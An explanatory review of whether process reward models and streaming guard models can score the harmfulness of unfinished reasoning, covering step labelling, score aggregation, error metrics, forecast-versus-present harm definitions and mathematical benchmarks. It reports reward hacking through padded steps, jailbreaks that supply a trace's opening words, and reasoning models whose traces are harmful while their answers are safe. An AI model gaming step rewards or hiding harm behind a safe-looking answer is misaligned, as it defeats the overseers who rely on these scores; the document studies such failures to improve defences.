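# Can step-level reward models reliably judge the harmfulness of unfinished reasoning?

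## What step-level reward models are and why they are applied to harm

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a language model's reasoning, whereas older methods scored only the finished answer. Researchers developed the method to catch mistakes in mathematics. More recently, they have trained similar scorers to detect harm, often while the language model is still writing.

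A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models first write a *reasoning trace*, in which they work towards an answer, and then write the final response. A *step* is a unit of the trace that receives its own score, and its size varies. In mathematics it is usually a line of working, and for an agent it can be an action. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for chatbots, uses the sentence, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the single token. The *prefix* is the prompt plus everything the model has written up to some point. A scorer that judges step five of an unfinished trace has only the prefix ending in step five.

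A reward model takes a text and returns a number for how good it is. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which training pushes a model towards outputs that earn higher numbers. An *outcome reward model* gives one number to a finished response. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds on solutions to hard mathematics problems. Their outcome model learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and they used its prediction at the last token as the score. Their process model learned to predict, at the end of every step, whether that step was correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the usual form as

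$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f_\theta$ is the trained model and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Some newer versions write a short critique of the step before they score it. Either way, the formula leaves open what the number means. That depends on the labels in the training data.

A *guard model* is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most guard models need the complete response, but a streaming guard can judge a partial one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a streaming guard that outputs, at every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. That probability nearly matches the formula above, with a step of one token and a safety label in place of a correctness label. Evidence about streaming guards therefore bears on step-level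 reward models for harm. A few systems are explicitly called reward models, such as the process reward model in *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which gives every reasoning step one score for logical coherence and another for whether it relies on an unsafe action.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people for them. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for ambiguous cases such as a valid but subtly misleading step. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the dataset, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step. They knew the correct final answer, and before starting they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. This test works only if someone already knows the right label, which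 is a safer assumption for algebra than for harm.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with repeated completions, a method known as Monte Carlo estimation. They cut a solution off after some step, had a language model finish it several times from that point, and checked each final answer against the known one. The label is a simple fraction:

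$$c_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

If three of eight completions from a step succeed, the step's "soft" label is 0.375 and its "hard" label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. Completing from every step is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to find the first error. The search starts with completions from the middle step, then moves to the later half if any of them succeeds and to the earlier half if none does.

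No human has to read a step, but the label now depends on both the step and the model that completes it. A strong model can recover from a bad step and make it look good. Harm labels produced this way also depend on the completing model. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen continuations per prefix, four from each of four open models, and averaged the harm scores that an existing guard model gave to the completed texts. Harm has no answer key, so even this method needs a judge to score the completed texts.

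That judge can also label the steps directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, prompted a large language model to verify solutions step by step. For safety, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, had GPT-4o split reasoning traces into small chunks and assign each chunk one of six labels, including inferring the user's intent, flagging a violated norm and stating harmful content directly. This labeling costs little, but a scorer trained on it inherits the judge's mistakes. Lenin and colleagues avoided this problem for part of their data by generating responses in which the harm begins at a point they had chosen in advance.

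### From many scores to one

Comparing two responses requires combining each one's step scores into a single number, such as the minimum, the last score or the product. For a solution whose steps have correctness scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, these are 0.4, 0.8 and about 0.26. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. The product penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54, even though no single step looks doubtful. In their tests, the product and the minimum performed almost equally well, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

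How step scores are combined matters more when the labels come from completions. Monte Carlo scores at steps three and four both estimate how the whole solution will end, so multiplying them counts the same event twice. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum suited models trained on labels from people or a judge.

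Harm scores run in the opposite direction, so the worst step has the highest score. Averaging, which Adak and colleagues use to rank responses, is risky here because it can hide a single harmful step. If one step has a harm score of 1 and nineteen others score 0, the average is 0.05. A streaming guard also has to act before the last score is available, so it needs a rule that can be applied as scores arrive. The rule in *HaloGuard 2.0* ends a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and later scores cannot reverse the verdict.

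### Four uses, and what a mistake costs in each

The oldest use is ranking. A language model writes many complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues picked from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. Ranking can work well despite many scoring errors. If the reward model rates every response 0.2 too high, the order stays the same, and an error matters only when it gives a bad response the highest score.

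In guided search, the system scores responses before they are finished, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. Zheng and colleagues list a safety method of this type, SAFFRON-1, which reduces the number of compute-intensive calls to the reward model. The system cannot recover a branch it wrongly drops, and it makes many of these cuts when the prefix is short and gives little evidence of how the response will continue.

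Scoring errors do more damage in training, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Wang and colleagues gave a reward at the end of every step, so that the language model learned from its reasoning as well as its answers. Developers now do something similar for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) contains a judge prompt that gives half a point if the reasoning identifies every key risk in the request and another half if it contains nothing harmful. Training on a flawed reward can lead to *reward hacking*, where the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Step scores are easy to exploit in this way. If training adds up the rewards, ten empty but inoffensive steps can score higher than three useful ones. Zheng and colleagues report that summing encourages hacking and that step-level rewards are prone to padding.

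Stopping a response midway is the use most specific to harm. Here the score needs an absolute meaning, since there is no second response to compare it with and the guard acts at a fixed threshold. The 0.2 error that was tolerable in ranking would now cut off many harmless answers. Lenin and colleagues add two timing errors to the usual false alarms and misses: stopping early on a response that would have stayed safe, and stopping only after the user has seen the unsafe part.

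### Why score harm by step at all

One reason to apply step-level reward models to harm is that a trace can contain harm that the final response lacks. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each and had two language models rate the severity of traces and answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They describe a model that was asked how to poison someone's food and went through dosage and ways of masking the taste in its trace before refusing. Average severity was higher in the traces than in the answers for every model. The largest gap was only 0.028 points because most prompts led to little harm at either stage, so the case for looking at traces rests on the rare severe ones.

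*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade et al., 2026) measured how often a safe reasoning trace came with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. On 313 harmful requests, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-oss-20B to 26% for DS-Qwen2-14B. When an attacker supplied the opening words of the trace, the rate rose for four of the five models and barely changed for DS-Qwen2-14B. Under that attack, 97% of Gemma4-8B's answers were safe, but only 52% of its traces were. The rate therefore depends heavily on the model and on whether someone is attacking it.

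*HarmThoughts* (2026) concludes that rewarding only final outputs during training can favour the model with worse reasoning. Among seven requests on which two models received different safety verdicts for their final outputs, the model with the safer verdict had the larger share of harmful steps in two. These two cases illustrate the problem but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

How much a harmful step matters depends on who sees the trace. Li and colleagues point out that users may read it, and that developers may log it or pass it to other tools. If none of that happens, the step matters mainly for what it indicates about the final answer.

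The other reason applies to ordinary chatbot answers as well. Chatbots usually display a response as they write it, so a check on the complete text can come after the user has read the dangerous part. Withholding the whole response until the check is done makes the user wait. *SentGuard* instead holds one sentence in a hidden buffer and releases it after the check, but that check still happens without the rest of the response. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two faults of streaming guards to the missing text. They block sensitive but harmless answers, and they miss harm drawn out by a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safety training).

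### Counting the errors

Most studies of guard models report the same few figures. Take an invented test of 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 850 | 900 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 80 of 130, or 62%. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. *F1* combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 70%. The *false alarm rate*, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that the guard flags, 50 of 900, or 5.6%.

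Precision and F1 change with the share of responses that are harmful, even if the guard stays the same. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, which is closer to ordinary traffic. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the guard catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 55 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 13%, so most of the responses it flags in use can be harmless even if it scores well on a benchmark with many harmful responses.

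Kavumba and colleagues report an F1 of 97.5% and a recall of 95.1% on a streaming test of 813 responses. All 813 are unsafe, so false alarms are impossible, precision is automatically 100%, and F1 adds no information beyond recall. They measured a false alarm rate of 4.5% on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

F1 also doesn't show whether a guard is judging the prompt or the response. An early version of *HaloGuard 2.0* averaged an F1 of 72.8% over six benchmarks. But when Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had largely been scoring the prompt. Nearly all the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could fit the data while learning little from the responses themselves.

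A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show whether step-level reward models reliably judge the harmfulness of unfinished reasoning. People have to agree on which steps are harmful, or the reward model has no stable labels to learn from. Its scores then have to match those labels on unseen traces, with a false alarm rate that users can tolerate. If the scores are used to stop a response, they have to rise before the harm reaches anyone. They also have to stay accurate when an attacker tries to fool the reward model or when another model is trained against its scores. A reward model can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Which ones it needs to meet depends on whether its score describes the harm already written, predicts the harmfulness of the finished response, or measures how much one step changes that prediction.

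## Three things a harm score for an unfinished response could measure

Kavumba and colleagues use the unfinished response "To build a bomb, first you must" to distinguish two kinds of streaming guard. One scores only the words already written, and can rate this text as safe because it contains no instructions yet. The other predicts the rest of the response, and should give a high harm score because most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful. Both scores can be right because they measure different things. A third kind of score measures how much the latest step changed the prediction.

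### The definitions

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ steps and $Y$ for the finished response. *Harm already present* depends only on the prompt and the text so far:

$$C_t = C(x, y_{1:t})$$

A harm score could measure how harmful the text so far is, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of which model wrote it or what might come next. To give each step its own value, a scorer judges how much harm the newest step contains when read together with everything before it.

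The *forecast of harm* is an expected value:

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(x, Y) \mid x, y_{1:t}\right]$$

Here $H$ is a judgement of the finished response. If $H$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, $V_t$ is the probability that the finished response will be harmful. The symbol $q$ is whatever continues the text, usually a language model. $V_0$ is the forecast from the prompt alone.

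The *change in forecast* is the difference that one step makes:

$$\Delta_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

The choice of $q$ affects how well the guard works. Kavumba and colleagues varied the source of the sampled continuations while holding the rest of the training and testing fixed. With continuations from Llama 3 8B, the guard stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, compared with 85.9% with continuations from Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also advise against using models that refuse too often or turn any opening into something harmful. That is sensible for building a guard, but it means they chose $q$ for the quality of the labels it produces. If the guarded model refuses more often than their usual mixture of four models, the forecast will be too high for it.

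### One trace, three rankings

In an invented example, a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and the model reasons in four steps before it refuses.

| Step | Content | Harm already present | Forecast of harm | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prompt only | – | 0.40 | – |
| 1 | Restates the request | 0 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2 | Notes that an ex-partner could probably guess the security questions | 0.3 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
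| 3 | Realises that the account's owner has not agreed, and decides not to help | 0 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| 4 | Plans a short refusal | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The forecast covers only the answer the user will see. At the start, 40 of every 100 answers this model would give to the prompt are harmful.

All three scores rank step 2 highest, but they order the other steps differently. Harm already present is zero for steps 1, 3 and 4. The forecast ranks the steps 2, 1, 3, 4 from most to least harmful. The change in forecast ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, because the model changes course at step 3 and only carries out that decision at step 4. Someone looking for the step that prevented the harm would correctly pick step 3 using the change in forecast, but would pick step 4 using the lowest forecast.

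Even the agreement on step 2 is specific to this example. A step such as "Sure, here is how" can greatly raise the forecast without containing anything harmful. A step that repeats a dangerous detail from earlier in the trace has harmful content but barely changes the forecast.

The table lists the harm in each step separately. For the prefix as a whole, the worst harm so far is 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, because the prefix still contains step 2 after step 3 is added. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming guard, adopts the corresponding rule that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not change the verdict back to safe. This rule doesn't apply to the forecast, which can fall from 0.70 to 0.02 and be correct both times.

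Which score is needed depends on the use. A guard that releases a visible answer one sentence at a time needs a score for harm already present, because a later refusal cannot take back what the user has read. A forecast can let the guard stop a harmful response earlier, but the guard will also stop some responses that would have ended well. With a threshold of 0.6 on the forecast, it would stop the invented trace at step 2, where the forecast is 0.70, and the user would never see the refusal. The forecast could still be accurate, since a correct 0.70 means that three in ten traces that reach this point end safely. Checking its accuracy therefore takes many traces.

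Guided search needs the forecast because it chooses between branches, most of which contain no harm yet. A score for harm already present would be zero for nearly all of them.

When training scores each step by the change in forecast, the scores add up to the last forecast minus the first, here 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38. An empty step that leaves the forecast unchanged scores zero, which removes the incentive for padding. This protection depends on the quality of the forecasts, because training can still favour steps that lower the estimate without lowering the real risk. Training also changes the model, and therefore the $q$ behind the estimates.

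The change in the forecast after a step shows how much that step revealed about the ending, so the forecast can rise sharply after a step that is not itself harmful. If the forecasts are accurate, the average change over all the next steps the model might write is zero. For example, a forecast of 0.45 could have an equal chance of moving to 0.70 or to 0.20.

### Scoring a prefix by its best or worst continuation

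For harm, neither the single worst nor the single best continuation is a good substitute for the average over continuations, even though only the average depends on the model that writes them.

Almost any prefix can have a harmful continuation. After "I can't help with that", a model could still write "but if I could, I would start by" and then give full instructions. The worst case is therefore about 1 in every row of the table, even the one where the model has settled on a refusal.

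The best case has the opposite problem, because almost any prefix can also continue into a refusal. If $H$ scores only the final answer, the best case is 0 in every row. If $H$ also counts harm in the trace, the best continuation adds no further harm, so the best case is 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, the same as the worst harm so far.

What developers can compute is the worst or best of a sample, and that does carry information. Kavumba and colleagues trained guards on the highest, the average and the lowest harm score among their sixteen continuations per prefix:

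| Training label | Stopped in time | Never stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of sixteen | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of sixteen | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Using the highest score among the continuations is the cautious choice, since it gives more timely stops but also more false alarms. However, the meaning of that score depends on how many continuations the developer samples. Suppose 5% of the continuations from some prefix are harmful. The average score stays near 0.05 however many are sampled, but the chance that at least one is harmful is 56% with sixteen continuations and over 99% with a hundred. As the number of continuations grows, the label therefore drifts towards the uninformative worst case.

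The strongest argument for a best-case score comes from work on text quality, where higher numbers are better. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, want a prefix to have the score of its best possible completion. Searching all completions is impossible, so they train the reward model to satisfy a local condition:

$$V(x, y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(x, y_{1:i+1})$$

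Each prefix should score as high as its highest-scoring one-token extension. If that holds at every position, the empty prefix scores as high as the highest-scoring complete response.

Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue against averages with a small example. One prefix can lead to a response worth 6 or a response worth −6, and the language model produces each half the time. Another prefix always leads to a response worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so scoring by average ranks the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the response worth 6. They conclude that the value of a prefix should not depend on the language model at all, since the method is supposed to improve that model.

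Whether that follows depends on what picks the continuation. A search procedure picks the next tokens itself, so it can steer toward the continuation that scores 6. A guard only monitors another model's output, and that model will produce the −6 half the time, so 0 is the right summary for the guard. Even their search isn't certain to reach the 6, because it combines the reward with the language model's own probabilities and then samples.

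The best-case rule does seem to work for steering. In a summarisation test, the method that uses it reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.15 for a method based on averages. The two reward models also differ in design and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the rule alone. Even if the rule steers well towards quality, it may measure harm poorly, because an unfinished response can nearly always continue into a refusal, which will usually be the least harmful continuation.

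### What training on finished responses leaves open

The definitions so far assume that someone set out to measure one of the three quantities. But many reward models learn only from complete responses. Developers then apply them to prefixes, and it isn't obvious that the resulting number measures anything.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove a result about this. They consider reward models that learn from pairs of complete responses, one of which people preferred. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the winner $w$ beats the loser $l$, and training minimises

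$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, w) - r(x, l)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the same function as before. Their Theorem 1 is that a model trained this way may give any value whatsoever to a prefix.

The proof treats the score of a text as the sum of rewards for its tokens, so that each token's reward is the difference between two successive prefix scores. Training settles the total for the complete response. It doesn't settle how that total divides among the tokens, because there are many more unknowns than equations. Take a four-token response with a total of 3, and three invented reward models:

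| Reward model | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 50 | −50 | 0 | 3 |

If the three models give the same reward to every complete response, they have the same training loss. Model A gives zero reward until the last token, which is the example Rashid and colleagues (2024) use. If a system used Model A to guide generation token by token, the reward would have no influence until the final token. The same argument applies to a guard model trained on safe and unsafe labels instead of preferences, if the labels cover only complete responses, because its loss never includes a prefix.

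The theorem is about what the training leaves undetermined, and it does not show that every such model fails on prefixes. A neural network processes partial and whole responses with the same weights, and some whole responses are short, so it may still score prefixes sensibly. How much accuracy a particular guard loses on prefixes has to be measured.

The same paper's experiments gave mixed results. On summarisation, guiding a small language model with a full-response reward model raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, which would be surprising if the prefix scores were pure noise. Some of the gain may have come from always taking the top-scoring token, since the unguided model sampled its tokens. Under the same rule, guidance from a reward model with extra training on prefixes achieved an average reward of 2.06. On dialogue, the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well.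 On translation, guidance from the full-response model slightly lowered quality, by less than the margin of error.

Two people also compared pairs of summaries, some cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and picked the more promising one in each pair. The full-response reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut-off pairs, respectively, which is about chance. This evidence is weak because there were only ten pairs at each length, before ties were removed. People also find half-finished summaries hard to compare, so the low agreement may not be entirely due to the reward model.

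### What the repair estimates

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues (2024) propose is to train on prefixes as well. They cut the winner and the loser to the same length $i$ and let each piece inherit the label of the response it came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, w_{1:i}) - r(x, l_{1:i})\big)\right]$$

Nobody has to judge an unfinished text. But the opening of a winning response need not be the better opening, so it is worth asking what the model learns. Their Lemma 2 gives the answer for unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. For prefixes $a_{1:i}$ and $b_{1:j}$ of responses $a$ and $b$,

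$$\sigma\big(r(x, a_{1:i}) - r(x, b_{1:j})\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(a \succ b \mid x, a_{1:i}, b_{1:j}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the completed version of $a$ beats the completed version of $b$, given how each begins. If completed responses that start like $a$ beat those that start like $b$ 70% of the time, the scores should differ by about 0.85, because $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.70$. The repaired model therefore learns to forecast the outcome of these comparisons, with the dataset serving as $q$. It learns nothing directly about the quality of the text written so far.

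Rashid and colleagues (2025) later criticised this dependence on the dataset. In their counterexample, the best response shares its opening with two poor ones, while a middling response opens differently. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best response beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. The shared opening loses two of the three comparisons, so it scores lower than the middling opening, although only the shared opening can lead to the best response. This is a fair criticism of a search method, but the low score is a correct forecast if future responses resemble the dataset, since two of the three responses that begin this way are poor. Future responses may not resemble the dataset, which is a problem for a harm score. A safety dataset might pair some phrase with harm far more often than ordinary traffic does, and the score would reflect the dataset's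 frequency.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of them leaves it unchanged, so this training gives no basis for stopping a response at a fixed harm score. The loss also compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding 5 to the scores of all ten-token prefixes and nothing to the others would leave it unchanged too. Lemma 2 allows the lengths $i$ and $j$ to differ, but this loss does not guarantee its result when they do. The change in forecast compares a prefix with a shorter one, so this loss does not determine it.

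Inherited labels do something similar when the labels are safe and unsafe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text) on whole conversations with one label each. They imagine two conversations with the same harmless beginning, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training pulls the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because half the examples that start this way are labelled harmful. A score of 0.5 is the right forecast for those two conversations, but they regard it as a mistake because they want the score to measure harm already present, and the beginning is harmless.

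To get it, they weight each position's error by $\exp(z_t/\tau)$, divided by the sum of these terms over the conversation. Here $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at position $t$, positive for harmful and negative for harmless, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. Suppose a conversation has one harmless position with a raw score of −3, followed by one harmful position with a raw score of +3. The harmless position gets about 0.25% of the weight, so calling it harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, even though the conversation is labeled harmful. A confident "harmful" score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty. The same conversations and labels can thus train a probe to forecast harm or to measure harm already present, depending on how the loss weights the errors.

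### What some existing systems measure

Few systems fit just one definition, and the token labels in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* combine two. A token counts as the start of the harm only if at least 85% of sampled continuations from it are unsafe or controversial and a judge model also finds the text so far unsafe. The judge is instructed not to guess what comes next. The developers added it because language models sometimes write harmful continuations regardless of the latest token, so the 85% test alone could mislabel harmless tokens. The bomb prefix would probably pass the 85% test but not the judge's, and so keep its safe label. Once a token meets both conditions, all later tokens are also labeled unsafe or controversial, so the label behaves like a measure of harm already present anywhere in the prefix.

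*FreoStream* combines them when the system runs instead of in the labels. A fast guard checks every token. When it flags one, a second model predicts a summary of what follows, reasons about it and classifies the text itself. The system blocks the text only if both models flag it. In the paper's example, a fast guard may block "how to overdose" at the last word even in a text about preventing overdoses. Averaged over four benchmarks, the second check cut the share of sensitive but harmless cases that were wrongly blocked or refused from 28.7% to 7.2%. The success rate of jailbreaks barely changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%. Looking ahead appears to remove many false alarms, but some of the gain could come from the extra reasoning, since only the second model writes out its reasoning.

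*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) ties the score for the whole response to the maximum of its token scores, so a harmful response must have at least one token that scores as harmful, and a benign response must have none. This rule alone doesn't determine which token is harmful, just as a full-response loss doesn't determine how the reward is divided. The system therefore doesn't rely only on the rule and also trains its token scorer with a separate loss. *Kelp* has only response labels. It trains the scores of the last few tokens towards the response's label and those of the first few towards benign, which assumes that harm appears late. A trace that begins with a dangerous detail and ends in a refusal violates this assumption.

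The clearest case of a score for harm already present is the one that Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, compute for each reasoning step, with 1 meaning fully safe:

$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{lexical}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{semantic}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{policy}}$$

The system computes the lexical part from a list of sensitive words and patterns, the semantic part with a small neural model that evaluates the step's meaning, and the policy part by checking the step against the wider chain of reasoning. None of these parts estimates how the response will end. For borderline steps, the system also scores several paraphrases and intervenes if the scores vary too much, but this only tests whether the same measure is stable across wordings.

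Because the weights are fixed, a step that fails the policy check completely but passes the other two checks scores 0.8, while a harmless step that fails only the word-list check scores 0.7. A step that is dangerous only in light of earlier steps can therefore be rated safer than a harmless mention of a forbidden word.

Pan and colleagues report that the full system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 58.97% to 12.31%. This result probably comes from 195 prompts rather than the full set of 20,000, because all the success rates they report correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 195, the size of a small sample they describe using for quick validation. Because the success rate counts only unsafe final responses, the result shows that scoring, cutting and rewriting steps made the answers safer, but not whether the individual step scores were right.

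### Does harm in discarded reasoning count?

The mismatch between scoring steps and testing answers raises a problem with $H$ itself. Step 2 of the invented trace contains a hint about breaking into an account. If the developer deletes the trace and the user sees only the refusal, it is unclear whether anything harmful happened.

One answer is that a deleted sentence does no harm, because it reaches nobody who could suffer from it or use it. On this view the refusal is a complete success, and penalising the reasoning that led to it only makes careful reasoning harder, since a model may have to work out how a request could hurt someone before it can tell that it should refuse.

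The other answer is yes, and several training methods assume it. The judge prompt in *SAVeR²* forbids the model to describe, speculate about or analyse specific materials, steps or techniques for a harmful act, even in its internal reasoning. One of the training rewards in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is 1 only if the thinking and the answer are both safe. Zhou and colleagues go further and, on harmful prompts, give a higher reward the earlier the trace shows awareness of the danger, and zero if it never does. The invented trace would therefore get a higher reward if the realisation came at step 1 instead of step 3.

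The best reason for answering yes is that whether a trace is discarded depends on the deployment rather than the text, and a trace that is private today may not stay private. *HarmThoughts* raises a concern about rewarding only final outputs, which also supports this answer. The drawback is a conflict within the *SAVeR²* reward, which also requires covering every key risk, because it can be hard to explain a risk fully without analysing the technique behind it.

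Both sides can accept the same value for harm already present, since step 2 has the same words either way, but they disagree about $H$, which changes the forecast. Suppose $H$ is now the larger of the harm in the trace and the harm in the answer, where a harmful answer scores 1, and suppose the trace adds no harm after step 2. The forecast becomes 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.79 at step 2, 0.37 at step 3 and 0.31 at step 4. It cannot fall below 0.3, even if the model firmly refuses. A guard with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag this trace to the end, which is correct under this definition of $H$.

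Li and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring the trace and the answer separately against twenty safety principles, and they record the worst violation as well as the average. Separate scores distinguish a severely harmful trace with a harmless answer from the reverse. The combined $H$ would be the same in both cases, although only the answer is certain to reach the user.

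## What mathematics shows about scoring unfinished reasoning

Mathematics is the most favorable domain for step-level scoring. Whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on who reads the working, so mathematics has no equivalent of the dispute about harm in discarded reasoning. A mathematician can also usually say exactly why a step fails. Even so, the results are mixed, and some of the good results depend on features of mathematics that harm lacks.

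### Ranking solutions with human step labels

Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model, trained on labels for each step, with an outcome reward model, trained on labels for final answers. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the researchers counted how often the solution each model ranked first had the right answer. The process model's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, a higher rate than the outcome model or majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

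The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. For the process model, the researchers had mostly picked "convincing" wrong solutions, which their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model replaced the human labellers and only the type of label varied. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Picking convincing wrong solutions also made the labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient, but this requires an automatic way to tell that an answer is wrong.

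The process model scored each step from the solution up to that point, so it did score unfinished reasoning. But the test used those scores only to rank finished solutions, which means a model can do well on it while locating the error at the wrong step.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether models can locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each solution, a model must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because their correctness is debatable. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and then correctly squares 2 to get 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether the squaring step is right.

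The labellers had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Three of them judged each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three labellers agreed, so the table covers only the rest.

| Problem set | First three agreed, solution has an error | First three agreed, no error | Right answers with a wrong step |
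|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions kept, and on a little under half of all solutions when the discarded ones are included. That is low, given that the experts had the reference solutions and that mathematical reasoning should have a right label.

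*ProcessBench* scores each model by the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly locates the error, and the share of error-free solutions that it passes. The paper calls this score F1, though it differs from the usual F1 of precision and recall. At release, the best existing open PRM scored 42.1, and a PRM that the researchers trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5. GPT-4o and o1-mini, general language models prompted to criticise the solutions, scored 61.9 and 87.9.

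The average obscures a large gap between the PRM's accuracy on correct and flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels passed 86.1% of error-free solutions but found the first error in only 29.8% of flawed ones. A safety guard with the same accuracy would rarely interrupt harmless reasoning, but it would miss most harmful reasoning.

The general models also had the advantage of seeing the complete solution, whereas a standard PRM scores each step without seeing later ones. The general models could also write out their own reasoning before answering. o1-mini's score of 87.9 therefore measures how well it judges steps in hindsight, and the benchmark cannot show how much of its lead came from seeing the ending.

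### Step checking in 2026

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much seeing the later steps helps a scorer locate the first error. Without those steps, their scorer picked the correct step in 49.2% of cases and the wrong step in 37.6%. With them, the share in the wrong step fell to 15.7%. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to detours that look like mistakes until later reasoning uses them.

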